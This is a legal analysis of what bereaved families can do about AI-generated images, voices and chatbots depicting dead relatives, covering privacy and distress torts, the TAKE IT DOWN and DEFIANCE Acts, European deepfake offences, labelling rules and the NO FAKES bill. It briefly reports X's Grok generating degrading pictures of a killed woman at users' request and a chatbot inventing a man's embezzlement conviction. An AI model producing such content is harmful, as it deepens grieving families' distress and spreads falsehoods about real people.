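One of the earlier cases they cited was a dispute over the tape of the *Challenger* astronauts' last words. NASA had already published a transcript, so the families objected to people hearing the voices. The judge accepted that each playing would cause them pain. That finding is useful to a family objecting to a cloned voice, although the *Challenger* voices were real.

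In *Catsouras*, a California court allowed a family to seek damages for invasion of survivor privacy. Earlier California decisions had held that a right to privacy dies with the person, but the court distinguished them because they all concerned accounts of someone's life. It reasoned that a picture of a corpse can invade only the privacy of the living, because it does not exist until its subject is dead. The court also allowed a negligence claim because the family's devastation was foreseeable, the conduct was morally blameworthy, and liability would encourage the Highway Patrol to control its officers. The Highway Patrol settled in 2012 for about $2.4 million.

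In 2021 another California appeal court described the privacy claim as "well-established", in a passage reproduced by the legal research company Alexi. But the Catsouras court limited the duty of care to officers who held the photographs as evidence, and noted that the case raised no question of press freedom. The Digital Media Law Project's *The Catsouras Photos* warned that any victim's relatives could now sue over newsworthy pictures.

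Brenda Marsh's two-year-old son, Phillip Buell, died of a head injury in 1983. A jury convicted her then boyfriend of murder, and a court set the conviction aside almost two decades later. Jay Coulter, the retired prosecutor, had kept an autopsy photograph of the child as a memento. He sent a copy to a newspaper and a television station with a memo on what he believed had happened.

In *Marsh v. County of San Diego* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the Constitution protects a parent's control over a dead child's remains, memory and images against unwarranted public exploitation by the government. A writer on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy was sceptical of a right that nobody had noticed before. Marsh still lost her case against Coulter, the former prosecutor who had copied her son's autopsy photographs. He had retired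 before he contacted the press, so he acted as a private citizen, and he was immune for the earlier copying because no court had yet recognised the right.

Her case did put later officials on notice. When the basketball player Kobe Bryant, his daughter Gianna and seven others died in a helicopter crash near Los Angeles in January 2020, sheriff's deputies and firefighters took photographs of the remains and shared them, in one instance with a bartender. His widow, Vanessa Bryant, and Chris Chester, who lost his wife and a daughter, sued the county. In August 2022 a federal jury awarded them a total of $31 million, which the court corrected to $30 million because of a mistake in the verdict form, NBC Los Angeles' *Jury Award in Kobe Crash Trial Corrected to $30M, Not $31M* reported. Bryant's share was $15 million.

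In February 2023 Los Angeles County agreed to pay the Bryant family $28.85 million, including the jury's $15 million award. The rest settled Vanessa Bryant's remaining state-law claims, any future claims by her children, and costs. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County agrees to $28.85-million settlement* (2023) reported that the county's total bill, including payments to other families and legal fees, was just over $51 million.

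The photographs never appeared online or in the media, but Bryant testified that she lived in fear that they would. The jury evidently regarded that fear as a serious injury. However, it was deciding whether officials had violated the families' civil rights, and families can bring that claim against a private user or company only if it acted together with the government. The awards are probably the largest that any American family has won over images of the dead, but they are a poor guide to what a family could win from a stranger who used an image generator.

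### From real pictures to invented ones

The reasoning in *Catsouras* seems at first to cover replicas. A video generated in 2025 of a man who died in 2014 did not exist in his lifetime either, so any privacy it invades must belong to the living. *Favish* supports the same conclusion, because the justices were protecting relatives' peace of mind from people who exploit their dead, and a fabricated picture can disturb that peace as badly as a real one.

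But the privacy tort at issue in *Catsouras* is the public disclosure of private facts, and an invented picture discloses no fact. Software made up the sexual image in the third test case, so it reveals nothing about the woman's body. A related tort, false light, covers misleading portrayals, but the right to sue generally belongs to the person portrayed and ends when that person dies.

Justice Aronson of the California Court of Appeal agreed with the result but would have limited relatives' privacy claims to photographs from an autopsy or taken for the coroner at a cordoned-off scene. He thought that relatives have a privacy interest in facts about the body because the law makes them responsible for burying it. He added that nobody has a general right to a fond memory of the dead, citing the daughters of the actor Errol Flynn, who lost claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and distress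 over a book that called their father a Nazi spy.

After that decision, the bookkeeper's widow is unlikely to have a claim over the chatbot's invented embezzlement conviction. Flynn's daughters had none over a published accusation of spying, and the chatbot's statement reached only one neighbour. American judges do not want relatives to use a distress claim in place of a defamation claim that the law refuses, just as French judges would not let relatives bypass the Press Act.

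The passage in *Favish* about the privacy of the living comes from *Schuyler v. Curtis* (1895), a case about a likeness made after death. Relatives tried to stop campaigners for women's causes from exhibiting a statue of a dead family member. The New York court agreed that relatives could have rights of their own but ruled against the family. A statue is an imperfect comparison for an AI replica because nobody mistakes it for a recording, but the judges plainly did not think that a family could veto a respectful likeness.

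In *Loft*, a Florida court declined to bar every privacy claim by relatives, and held that conduct towards a dead person might be bad enough to give the immediate family a claim of their own. It noted that the author had not invented the ghost stories, slandered the captain or displayed grotesque pictures of his body. A user who fabricates a degrading picture of a dead person does at least one of these things, and often two.

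The exception does not, however, cover portrayals that are merely inaccurate or dramatised. The film *The Perfect Storm*, about a fishing boat lost in 1991, included a made-up scene in which the captain, Billy Tyne, berates his crew for wanting to go home. His daughters sued. In *Tyne v. Time Warner Entertainment Company* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, found that the exception did not apply and rejected their privacy claim.

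Under this standard, a claim over the clip of Robin Williams chatting on a park bench would fail, and a claim over the sexual image would have a real chance. The Crecente chatbot falls between them. It had a false biography and impersonated a murdered girl for strangers' amusement, which seems worse than a ghost story, but a court could also regard it as a tasteless fiction. The number of people who saw the sexual image could also matter. When Florida police showed a young man's autopsy pictures to a few outsiders, his mother and sister lost their privacy claim because so few people had seen them. A California court found letters to about twenty people sufficient, so a local online group would probably be large enough there.

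In *Horcasitas*, the Arizona judges objected to the synthetic part of the video, not the genuine footage. In privacy law, however, it has been easier to sue over real pictures than fake ones. A forger can therefore avoid liability where someone who leaked a real photograph would be liable, which is hard to defend when the family cannot tell that the picture is fake.

### From officials to strangers

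The families whose lawsuits were most successful sued people who had special access to the body. O'Donnell and Reich had the photographs only because of their employer's investigation, and the Los Angeles deputies reached the crash site because of their jobs. A stranger who downloads a yearbook picture has made no promise to anyone, so a negligence claim modelled on *Catsouras* would probably fail for lack of a duty.

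Relatives can sometimes sue private defendants. Courts allowed privacy claims against a Kentucky photographer in 1912 and a Georgia hospital in 1930, but in each case the parents had entrusted the defendant with their child's body. A Florida case about a company that broadcast pictures of a dead child's remains is a closer precedent for claims against strangers. The appeal court held that the parents had properly alleged intentional infliction of emotional distress but dismissed their privacy claim, according to Lexplug's *Armstrong v. H & C Communications, Inc*, a summary for law students. One judge would have allowed both claims. The distress tort does not require a prior relationship, so it is the more promising claim against a user who knows the family only from the internet.

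### Three versions of the Williams clip

As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided a claim by relatives for their own distress over AI content about the dead. The families of Robin Williams and the comedian George Carlin publicly condemned the Sora videos, as the OECD's *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025) records, but their statements did not put a claim before a court. Carlin's estate sued in January 2024 over an hour-long AI imitation of his stand-up, but it relied on copyright and publicity rights, and the makers settled within months by agreeing to take the imitation down. The claim by Presley's rights holders against Suno also concerns property. How a court would treat a relative's claim for distress can therefore only be predicted.

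When a user sends the clip to the daughter, Zelda Williams, she is clearly the target. If the clip is affectionate and the sender thinks she will enjoy it, she cannot show outrageous conduct or the necessary state of mind. Her public request in October 2025 changes this somewhat, because conduct can become outrageous when the person doing it knows that the other is especially vulnerable to it. A fan who had read her post and kept sending clips would be at some risk of liability, though a single harmless clip would probably still not be enough.

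She received much worse in 2014, when users of Twitter, now X, sent her doctored pictures that purported to show her father's body days after he died. A realistic AI version of that message would easily satisfy the first two elements. The First Amendment defence would be weak, because a private message designed to torment a grieving daughter adds nothing to public debate, and a fake presented as a real photograph makes a false claim of fact. TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law training site, similarly argued that the Catsouras family could have sued some of the individuals involved for intentional infliction. The remaining difficulty is finding the sender and collecting damages, because the sender may be anonymous, abroad or penniless.

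If a user posts the clip publicly, which is how most of the Sora videos circulated, Zelda Williams would almost certainly lose. The user was entertaining strangers, and in California recklessness is not enough when the plaintiff was not present. *Hustler* would also give the user a defence, since her father was famous and the clip does not purport to be true. The result could change if the user had tagged her in a video re-enacting her father's death, because the post would then be a message to her that others could also see.

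Drew Crecente would face the same obstacle but fewer constitutional problems. He would have to find out who created the chatbot profile of his daughter and show that the person wanted to hurt the family. The claim would fail if the creator was a stranger who liked true crime, but it could succeed if the creator had a grudge against the Crecentes, even though the company took the chatbot down when it learned of it.

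A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress fails against a developer that supplied the tool without knowing about the particular use, because the developer neither intended to distress the family nor directed its conduct at them. Relatives could argue that a company that lets users animate dead celebrities knows that some of those celebrities' children will suffer. OpenAI certainly knew this after October 2025, when families had complained by name. But knowing that a product will distress someone is much weaker than knowing that a particular person is very likely to suffer severely, and a California court would still ask whether the relative was the target or was present.

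A specific complaint makes the argument stronger. If a daughter sends the company the prompts that produce sexual clips of her father, and its model keeps producing them for months, she can at least argue that the company knew about her and continued anyway. Even then, she would have to show that a failure to act was outrageous conduct, and a company that also hosts the clips would invoke the federal immunity that platforms have for users' posts. Drew Crecente could not make this argument because Character.AI removed the Crecente profile on the day of the complaint.

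## Deepfake laws and whether they cover the dead

In the past few years, legislators in many countries have passed laws against deepfakes, which are realistic AI fakes of real people. Most legislators had living victims in mind, typically women whose faces had been put into sexual pictures. These laws may help bereaved families because few of them require the dead person to have been famous or their likeness to have a market, the requirements on which publicity claims usually fail. But a family must first establish that the "person" or "individual" in the statute can be someone who has died. It must also find out who may complain in that person's place, and whether a complaint leads to money, to removal or only to a prosecution.

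The obvious test of whether deepfake laws cover the dead is the case in which a former colleague made a sexual image of a dead woman, which her husband came across online.

### Asking a platform to remove the picture

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which became U.S. federal law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Both provisions cover AI fakes as well as real pictures. The Act defines an "identifiable individual" as someone who appears in an intimate image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature is displayed. It does not specify whether that person must be alive.

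The request must come from the identifiable individual or from "an authorized person acting on behalf of such individual". A dead person cannot authorise anyone, and any permission they gave in life will normally have lapsed when they died. An executor could argue that the law of wills gives them that authority. But the request must also state that the identifiable individual believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. An executor cannot truthfully say that someone who died before the image was made believes this, so the drafters evidently did not have the dead in mind.

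The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026 and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests, according to an FTC press release (2026). In its advice to the public, the FTC invites reports from people who appear in an image, parents of a child who does, and anyone acting for a person who has "given you permission". The advice does not mention the dead.

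The law firm ZwillGen says the most significant open question about the Act may be what exactly triggers a platform's duty to remove something. Even so, a widower may find it easier to get an image of his late wife removed than the Act's wording suggests. The Act protects a platform that removes an apparently unlawful image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, while a platform that wrongly refuses risks a penalty. Platform staff therefore have little reason to ask whether the woman in the image is alive.

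However, the widower cannot force the platform to act. Only the Commission can enforce the rule, and a penalty would not go to him. The duty covers only the image he reports and known identical copies, so if the colleague generates a slightly different picture, the widower has to send another request.

### Prosecuting the person who posted it

Under the Act's criminal provisions, a person who knowingly publishes a realistic intimate forgery of an identifiable adult can go to prison for up to two years. Prosecutors must show that the adult did not consent and had not voluntarily exposed, in public or commercially, what the picture shows, and that what it shows is not a matter of public concern. They must also show that the publication either "is intended to cause harm" or caused harm to that adult.

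That last element matters most for the dead. The words about intention do not specify whom the publisher must intend to harm. If the colleague posted the picture to humiliate the widower, a prosecutor can argue that this is enough. But if he posted it to amuse the group, the prosecutor has to prove harm to the dead woman, and most judges would doubt that anything can still harm her. American courts draw a similar line in distress claims.

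Congress set a different test for children under eighteen, making it a crime to publish the forgery if the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to gratify anyone's sexual desire. The part about sexual desire requires no injury to the child, so it is easier to apply to a dead child than the adult rule is to a dead adult. It is also a crime to threaten to publish a forgery in order to intimidate, extort or cause mental distress. This could protect a widower being blackmailed with such a picture of his wife, although a defendant would argue that publishing the picture would be a crime only if she were alive.

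The defendant's best argument on that point is that Congress took the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law that expressly provides for victims who have died, section 6851 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, but left that provision out of the Act. Courts tend to treat such omissions as deliberate and to read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. The prosecutor can point to the rule on restitution, which requires a convicted person to compensate the victim. The Act adopts the procedure of section 2264 of the federal criminal code, which allows a family member to assume a dead victim's rights. This is some evidence that Congress expected families to be involved, but it is equally consistent with Congress thinking only of victims who die after the crime.

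Even a prosecutor who won that argument could do nothing about many of the pictures that hurt families, because the federal definition requires a picture to show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple, or else sexual fluids or sexual conduct. On 7 January 2026 an immigration officer shot dead Renée Good, a mother of three, in Minneapolis. The same day, according to the civil-rights organisation SPLC, X's chatbot Grok generated pictures of her bloodied body in a bikini at users' request. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1385* lists her family among those allegedly harmed. The bikini pictures fall outside the federal definition, and a defendant could also argue that her killing was a matter of public concern.

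### A federal claim that mentions the dead

Section 6851 lets people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them while knowing that they did not consent, or recklessly disregarding whether they did. If the person in the image is dead, the representative of the estate, "another family member" or someone the court appoints may assume that person's rights, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. The section bars only the defendant from this role, which matters when the defendant is the dead person's estranged husband.

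This is very generous to relatives. They do not have to register anything or show that the dead person was famous. The statute does not rank them, so a sister can sue, whereas she inherits nothing under California's default rules for publicity rights. The court can let the relative sue under a pseudonym and order the defendant to stop displaying the picture. The relative can recover legal fees and either actual damages or a fixed $150,000. The fixed sum avoids the problem that defeated Helmut Kohl's widow in Germany, because nobody has to put a figure on a dead person's suffering.

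The first of two doubts about it concerns disclosures made after the death. A woman who died before the colleague posted the picture never had a claim, so a defendant could argue that there were no rights for her husband to assume. I think most courts would find that the wording favours the husband, because it groups the dead with children and incapacitated people.

 The members of that group have in common that they cannot sue for themselves.

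The more serious doubt is whether the statute covers a real face on a generated body. It applies to images of a person whose "body appears in whole or in part", and Congress passed it with leaked private pictures in mind. In the colleague's picture, only the face is the woman's, and software generated the naked body. A court might decide that a face is part of a body, but the defendant could reasonably argue that the picture does not show her at all.

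U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, as the Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, would remove that argument by extending section 6851 to realistic intimate forgeries while keeping the provision for the dead. The husband could sue the colleague for knowingly disclosing the picture, or for making it intending to disclose it, without having to prove that it harmed his wife. He could claim $150,000 and punitive damages, and ask the court to order the colleague to delete the picture. He could also sue a member of the group who had knowingly asked for the picture and received it.

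Parts of the bill still work poorly when the person depicted is dead. If someone makes a forgery and keeps it to himself, the claimant has to show that the maker knew the victim was likely to suffer harm from it, or recklessly ignored this. The fixed sum rises to $250,000 if the forgery is connected with stalking or harassment of the person depicted, so using it to harass a dead woman's widower would not count. The ten-year time limit for suing starts when the person depicted "reasonably discovers" the violation. A dead person cannot do that, so a judge would presumably count from the day the family found out.

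The House of Representatives had still not voted on the bill in mid-November 2026, when CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol* (2026) described it as stalled. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not pass it before its December break.

### Texas and New York

States have their own laws on sexual deepfakes, and whether they cover the dead can depend on a definition elsewhere in the state's code. Texas makes it an offence to produce or distribute a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person it appears to depict. Under the state's Penal Code, "person" includes an individual, defined as "a human being who is alive". Producing or distributing a sexual deepfake of a dead person is therefore not an offence under that section, whatever its content or the intent behind it.

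New York law covers the dead only in part. The legislature created a publicity right for the dead together with a civil claim over sexually explicit depictions, and an earlier bill published by the New York State Senate had already paired them. The publicity provisions define a "deceased performer", but the provisions on sexual depictions give the claim to the depicted individual and have no equivalent for the dead. The registered heirs of a dead actress can therefore use the publicity provisions against someone who makes a pornographic replica video of her, while the family of an unknown woman has no such right, although the insult is the same and she never chose a public life.

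Other states limit the claim by requiring harm. WomensLaw's *§ 7803. Civil action* reproduces a state statute that gives a claim to an identifiable "depicted individual" who "suffers harm", including emotional distress. The husband's distress does not meet this requirement because he is not the person depicted.

### Denmark's fifty years after death

In the summer of 2025, the Danish government published a draft amendment to its copyright statute, which it planned to bring into effect on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, nobody may make available to the public a realistic digital imitation of a person's physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, without that person's consent. The protection would last until fifty years after the end of the year of the person's death.

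The draft rule applies to everyone, famous or not, and does not require sexual content, deception, harm or bad intentions. It would clearly cover the sexual image, which is realistic and which the colleague published without anyone's consent. The draft exempts caricature, satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The colleague's picture fits none of the exempt categories.

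The Danish draft is weakest on consent after a death. Heirs presumably give it, as they do for a dead author's copyright, but heirs are not always the people who are grieving. The draft also leaves compensation largely to Denmark's general law of damages, so a family could count only on having the content removed. Critics of the proposal objected to treating a face like a novel, since copyright exists to reward people for making things. The comparison is still useful for bereaved families, because copyright normally lasts for decades after the author's death and doesn't depend on a theory about whether the dead can suffer.

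### Offences in Italy, France and England

Italy's deepfake offence, article 612-quater of the Penal Code, has been in force since October 2025. It punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, AI-falsified images, videos or voices that could deceive people into thinking they are genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Normally the injured person has to file a complaint before prosecutors can act.

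On the natural reading of article 612-quater of the Italian Penal Code, the person harmed is the person imitated, and she is dead. But the article does not require them to be the same person, so the husband could argue that he is the victim and that he did not consent. Italian judges may not extend criminal provisions by analogy, and legislators seem to mention the dead expressly when they want to include them. The Penal Code's defamation rules let close relatives complain about an offence to a dead person's memory, but article 612-quater has no such rule. If a court did accept the husband as a victim, he could claim damages within the criminal trial.

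French law has two relevant offences, both in their present form since a May 2024 reform. Article 226-8 of the Penal Code covers AI-generated images or speech of a person published without consent, unless it is obvious that an algorithm produced them or the publisher expressly says so. Article 226-8-1 covers sexual fakes and has no exception for obvious or labelled ones. It carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 when the publication is online.

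Whether a dead woman is a "person" under these articles is unsettled, but her family has a good precedent. In 1998, after *Paris-Match* printed photographs of President Mitterrand on his deathbed, the criminal judges of the Cour de cassation held that the offence of taking and publishing private pictures protects a person whether living or dead, and that permission must come from those entitled to give it. The defence would cite the civil judges' opposite view. It would also point out that the National Assembly rejected an amendment requiring heirs' consent while the reform was before parliament, though deputies may reject an amendment for many reasons.

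Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, notes that 2025 legislation in England and Wales made it an offence to create or request an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented. She surveys several countries and finds a trend towards offences like this, which do not require proof of the offender's motives. The trend should help families, because a dead woman has plainly not consented to a picture made after her death, whereas harm to her is very hard to prove. But the English offence is in the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which has a separate offence for sexual acts with a corpse, so a defendant could argue that "another person" elsewhere in the Act means a living one.

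A 2024 EU directive requires all member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. It covers fakes likely to cause serious harm "to that person", meaning the person depicted, so prosecutors in a state that copies the wording will have the same difficulty as American prosecutors in proving harm when that person is dead.

### Why a label does little for the family

The European Union and China also rely on labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A discreet notice is enough for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. Anyone may complain to the national authority about a breach, so a relative needs no special status. The authority can fine the offender but cannot award the relative anything, and adding the label ends the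 breach.

The duty to label also does not apply to most of the people who upset families. The AI Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which covers the colleague and nearly everyone who made a Sora clip of Robin Williams. An advertising agency that animates a dead actor does have to label the result.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. AI services must put visible labels on generated text, images, audio and video, and hidden labels in the files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and users must declare AI content when they post it. In April 2026 China's internet regulator published draft measures on digital virtual humans, meaning computer-generated figures that look or talk like people. The draft requires prominent labels on these figures and forbids using someone's personal information to make them without consent.

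A rule requiring consent does not by itself settle who can consent for the dead. China's data protection statute lets close relatives consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's data unless that person arranged otherwise, but a right to delete a photograph is different from a right to permit an avatar. For now, a family's strongest legal basis in China is the Supreme People's Court's guidance on "AI resurrection", which relies on relatives' right to sue rather than on labelling rules.

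Labels would have some value in the sexual-image case, because neighbours who saw the picture would at least know that the woman had never posed for it. They would do almost nothing for Zelda Williams, who already knew that the videos of her father were fake. *'Digital desecrations'* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found more than twenty AI videos impersonating Renée Good on social media, including one in which she jokes about the shooting that killed her. Mantzarlis's publication flagged 102 videos to TikTok, which deleted 41 and put AI labels on some of the others. YouTube decided that three videos broke none of its rules and labelled one. A family that finds a mocking video of its dead daughter still online with a label is unlikely to feel that the platform has dealt with the complaint.

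A label can even make the family's position worse. In France, an ordinary deepfake is not an offence under article 226-8 if it is expressly labelled. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only forgeries that a reasonable person, viewing them as a whole, could not distinguish from authentic images, so the colleague might argue that a large "AI" stamp put his picture beyond the Act. The Senate anticipated this argument in the DEFIANCE Act, a bill whose findings state that labels do not mitigate the harm. Under the bill, an image can still count as a forgery whatever its label or context suggests.

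### The four test cases

The table shows what the husband in the sexual-image case could expect, assuming that everything happened in the place concerned.

| Law | Does it cover a dead woman? | Who can complain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN, removal | Unclear | The individual or an authorised person | Probably removal within 48 hours |
| TAKE IT DOWN, offence | Arguable if the user meant harm | Prosecutors decide | Prison or a fine; possibly restitution |
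| 15 U.S.C. 6851 | Yes, but perhaps not for AI images | Estate, a relative or a court appointee | $150,000 or actual damages; court order |
| DEFIANCE bill | Yes | The same | The same, plus punitive damages |
| Texas offence | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| Danish draft | Yes, for fifty years | Presumably the heirs | Removal; compensation under general law |
| Italian offence | Doubtful | The person harmed | Prison; damages if he counts as a victim |
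| French offence | Arguable | Prosecutors decide | Prison or a fine; possibly damages |
| EU labelling duty | Does not reach the colleague | Anyone | Nothing |

The two American laws most useful to him are the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers AI images but does not mention the dead, and section 6851, which mentions the dead but was not written for AI images. Until Congress passes the DEFIANCE Act, his most realistic course is to send the platform a removal request, signed as his wife's executor if he is one, and to sue under section 6851 in the hope that a court reads it broadly.

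No law on sexual images covers the performer's case, because Robin Williams is clothed and chatting on a bench. The Danish draft would protect his likeness until the end of 2064, although the user would probably plead parody for the sillier clips. In France, a label on the clip would be a defence, and the Italian offence covers only clips that could fool people. Elsewhere, his heirs depend on publicity statutes such as California's AB 1836, or on the NO FAKES bill if Congress enacts it.

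These laws do little for Jennifer Crecente's father. The Character.AI chatbot of his daughter used a real yearbook photograph, and its typed conversation did not imitate her face or voice. Even the Danish draft, the broadest of these laws, covers only physical characteristics. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to tell people they are talking to a machine, which Character.AI's users already knew.

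Deepfake laws are even less likely to help the bookkeeper's widow. Nearly every definition of a deepfake requires a picture, a sound or a video, and the false claim of a conviction was made in text. China's labelling rules do cover text, so a Chinese chatbot would have had to mark its answer as AI-generated. That label would probably have made little difference, because the neighbour knew he was asking a chatbot and believed it anyway.

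## The NO FAKES bill, worked through for a bereaved family

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Heirs would inherit this right even if the dead person was not famous. The bill is much broader than the DEFIANCE Act, which covers only sexual forgeries. Its lead sponsors in the Senate are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican.

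The bill has been put forward four times in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). A discussion draft appeared in 2023, and bills followed in 2024 and 2025. The current version, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026 and has a House companion, H.R. 8915. Donaldson (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the Senate bill unanimously on 18 June.

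The committee also rewrote the bill. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains the original text followed by the committee's substitute, which is the version senators would vote on. Senator Ted Cruz has since blocked the bill twice on the Senate floor, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### What counts as a replica

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or visual likeness. It must be a sound recording, an image, an audiovisual work or a transmission. The person either never gave the performance or gave one whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. The bill defines an individual as a human being, "living or dead", so a family would not face the problem it has under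 the Texas Penal Code, where a person has to be alive.

The bill covers still pictures, which California's AB 1836 leaves out. It would therefore cover the former colleague's sexual picture. It would also cover the pictures of Renée Good's body in a bikini, which fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act, if someone published them after the bill became law.

The bill does not count typed words as a replica, so it would give no remedy to the bookkeeper's widow, or to Drew Crecente for the messages a chatbot wrote in his daughter Jennifer's name. The yearbook photograph on the chatbot's profile was real, so it was not a replica either.

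The committee added a protection for accidental resemblance. An image generator may invent a face for an advertisement, and the face may happen to match a dead man's. The publisher is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the man either had no public recognition or had a likeness without commercial value. The colleague could not use this defence, because he started from a photograph of the woman.

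### Ten years, then five at a time

The bill treats the new right as property that a living person can license but not sell, and that creditors cannot take, even in bankruptcy. At death the right passes by will or under the ordinary rules of inheritance, whether or not the person ever made money from it. The heirs can then sell it, and the ban on involuntary transfers also ends, so the dead person's creditors may be able to take it.

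The right lasts for ten years after the death without any action by the right holder. The right holder can then renew it for five years at a time, up to seventy years after the death, so an estate that wants the full term has to renew twelve times. Each renewal requires authorised public use of the dead person's voice or likeness in commerce during the preceding two years. The right holder must show this use and file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who runs the federal Copyright Office, swearing to it under penalty of perjury.

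Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027, and the woman in the sexual-image case died that September. Her husband would hold the right until September 2037. If he refused every use of her face, as most widowers would, he would then lose the right, and the bill would no longer stop anyone from publishing replicas of her. To keep the right, he would have to use her likeness publicly in commerce between September 2035 and September 2037. The bill sets no minimum amount of use, so a memorial video on a public website might be enough, but a careful lawyer would hesitate to let him swear that it was.

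The rule sensibly aims to help film-makers find out whom to ask for permission, which gets harder each year that a right goes unused and unregistered. But it penalises the families who most want to leave their dead alone.

The committee's substitute addresses part of this problem. Under the original bill, an estate that obeyed Robin Williams's ban on commercial use might have had no use to show when renewing its rights. Under the substitute, a film or recording counts as authorised public use if it is commercially available and the dead person is readily identifiable in it. Williams's films are on sale, so the charity that apparently holds his rights could renew them without licensing anything.

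This helps performers most, because they leave recordings behind. It could also help some families, because the new sentence does not require the relatives to have approved the film. The parents of a murder victim could apparently renew their right because a streaming service sells a true-crime documentary they hate.

### People who died long ago

The right would cover people who died before the bill became law. If someone had died ten or more years before enactment, the right holder would have until 90 days after the law took effect to register. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment. The right holder would also have to show authorised public use during the two years before enactment, so an estate that had left a likeness unused could not qualify by licensing it after enactment.

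The bill describes this registration as voluntary, but in practice an estate that missed the deadline would have no right left, because the ten years would have ended without renewal. If the person died between eight and ten years before enactment, a transitional rule lets the right holder use either this procedure or the ordinary renewal.

The table is based on enactment on 1 January 2027, so the law would take effect on 30 June and the window would close on 28 September.

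| Person | Died | What the right holder must do | Latest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bela Lugosi | August 1956 | Nothing would help | Already past |
| Martin Luther King Jr. | April 1968 | Register by 28 September 2027 | April 2038 |
| Jennifer Crecente | 2006 | Register by 28 September 2027, if there is a use to show | 2076 |
| Robin Williams | August 2014 | Register by 28 September 2027 | August 2084 |
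| Kobe Bryant | January 2020 | Nothing until the last two years before January 2030 | January 2090 |
| The woman in the sexual-image case | September 2027 | Nothing until September 2035 | September 2097 |

Drew Crecente would probably fail at this stage even if someone made a replica video of Jennifer tomorrow. She died more than twenty years ago, so he would need to show a public use of her likeness in 2025 or 2026. If his charity has shown her picture, that might count. He might also be able to rely on the committee's sentence about films on sale. Most parents of people who died in 2006 could not rely on either.

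### Who can sue

Only the right holder and two other parties can sue. A parent or guardian can sue for a right holder who is under eighteen, which matters when the dead person leaves young children. A record company with an exclusive contract or licence can sue over a replica of its artist without the family's agreement.

Zelda Williams would therefore have no claim of her own if the foundation holds her father's rights. The parents of the woman in the accident would have no claim either if her husband inherited everything. Unlike California's statute, the bill has no rule for heirs who disagree, so it is unclear whether one of three children could license a replica that the other two opposed.

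A family has three years to sue from the day it discovered, or should have discovered, the replica. Liability covers only conduct after enactment, so nobody could recover for the clips that circulated in October 2025. A clip that stays online is a harder case, because making it available in 2027 is arguably new conduct.

### What a user would owe

A person is liable for displaying, distributing or otherwise making a replica available to the public without the right holder's authority. Making one and keeping it at home is lawful. The bill probably doesn't cover sending one privately to the dead man's daughter either, since its wording seems to concern the public, although that may be the cruellest use of a replica. She would have to rely on a claim for emotional distress.

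The user is liable only if they know that the material is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. Whoever typed the prompt knows that it is a replica, but could still claim to have assumed that the estate did not mind. A letter from the family would end that argument. The bill also protects individuals who remove the material as soon as they learn that it is unlawful.

If a user posts three replica clips of Williams, none of which falls under an exclusion, and leaves them up after the foundation writes to him, he owes $5,000 for each work, or $15,000 in total. If the foundation's actual losses plus his profits exceed that, he owes the larger sum instead. The court must also make him pay the foundation's reasonable legal fees. If he wins, he recovers his own fees only when the foundation sued in bad faith, which leaves families with less financial risk than California's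 rule that the loser always pays. The court can order him to remove the clips, and it can add punitive damages if he acted wilfully and with malice, fraud or knowledge that he was breaking the law.

The former colleague who posted the sexual picture would owe the husband $5,000 for one work, plus fees and possibly punitive damages. Section 6851 allows $150,000, but the husband would have to persuade a judge that a real face on a generated body is an intimate image of his wife, which the bill would not require.

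### What a company would owe

| Defendant | Minimum for publishing an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

Platforms worry about the last row. At $5,000 per display, 150 displays reach the $750,000 cap. If every viewing counts as a display, a clip viewed 150 times would cost a careless platform the full $750,000, and the three Williams clips would cost it $2.25 million. A service built on users' uploads is presumed not to have made a good-faith effort if it fails to register an agent for complaints within 90 days.

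But a platform becomes liable only after its agent has received a valid notice or a court order, or if it has deliberately avoided receiving one. It is not liable if it then removes the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. The $25,000 figure applies to a platform that generally follows the rules but fails to do so for a particular clip.

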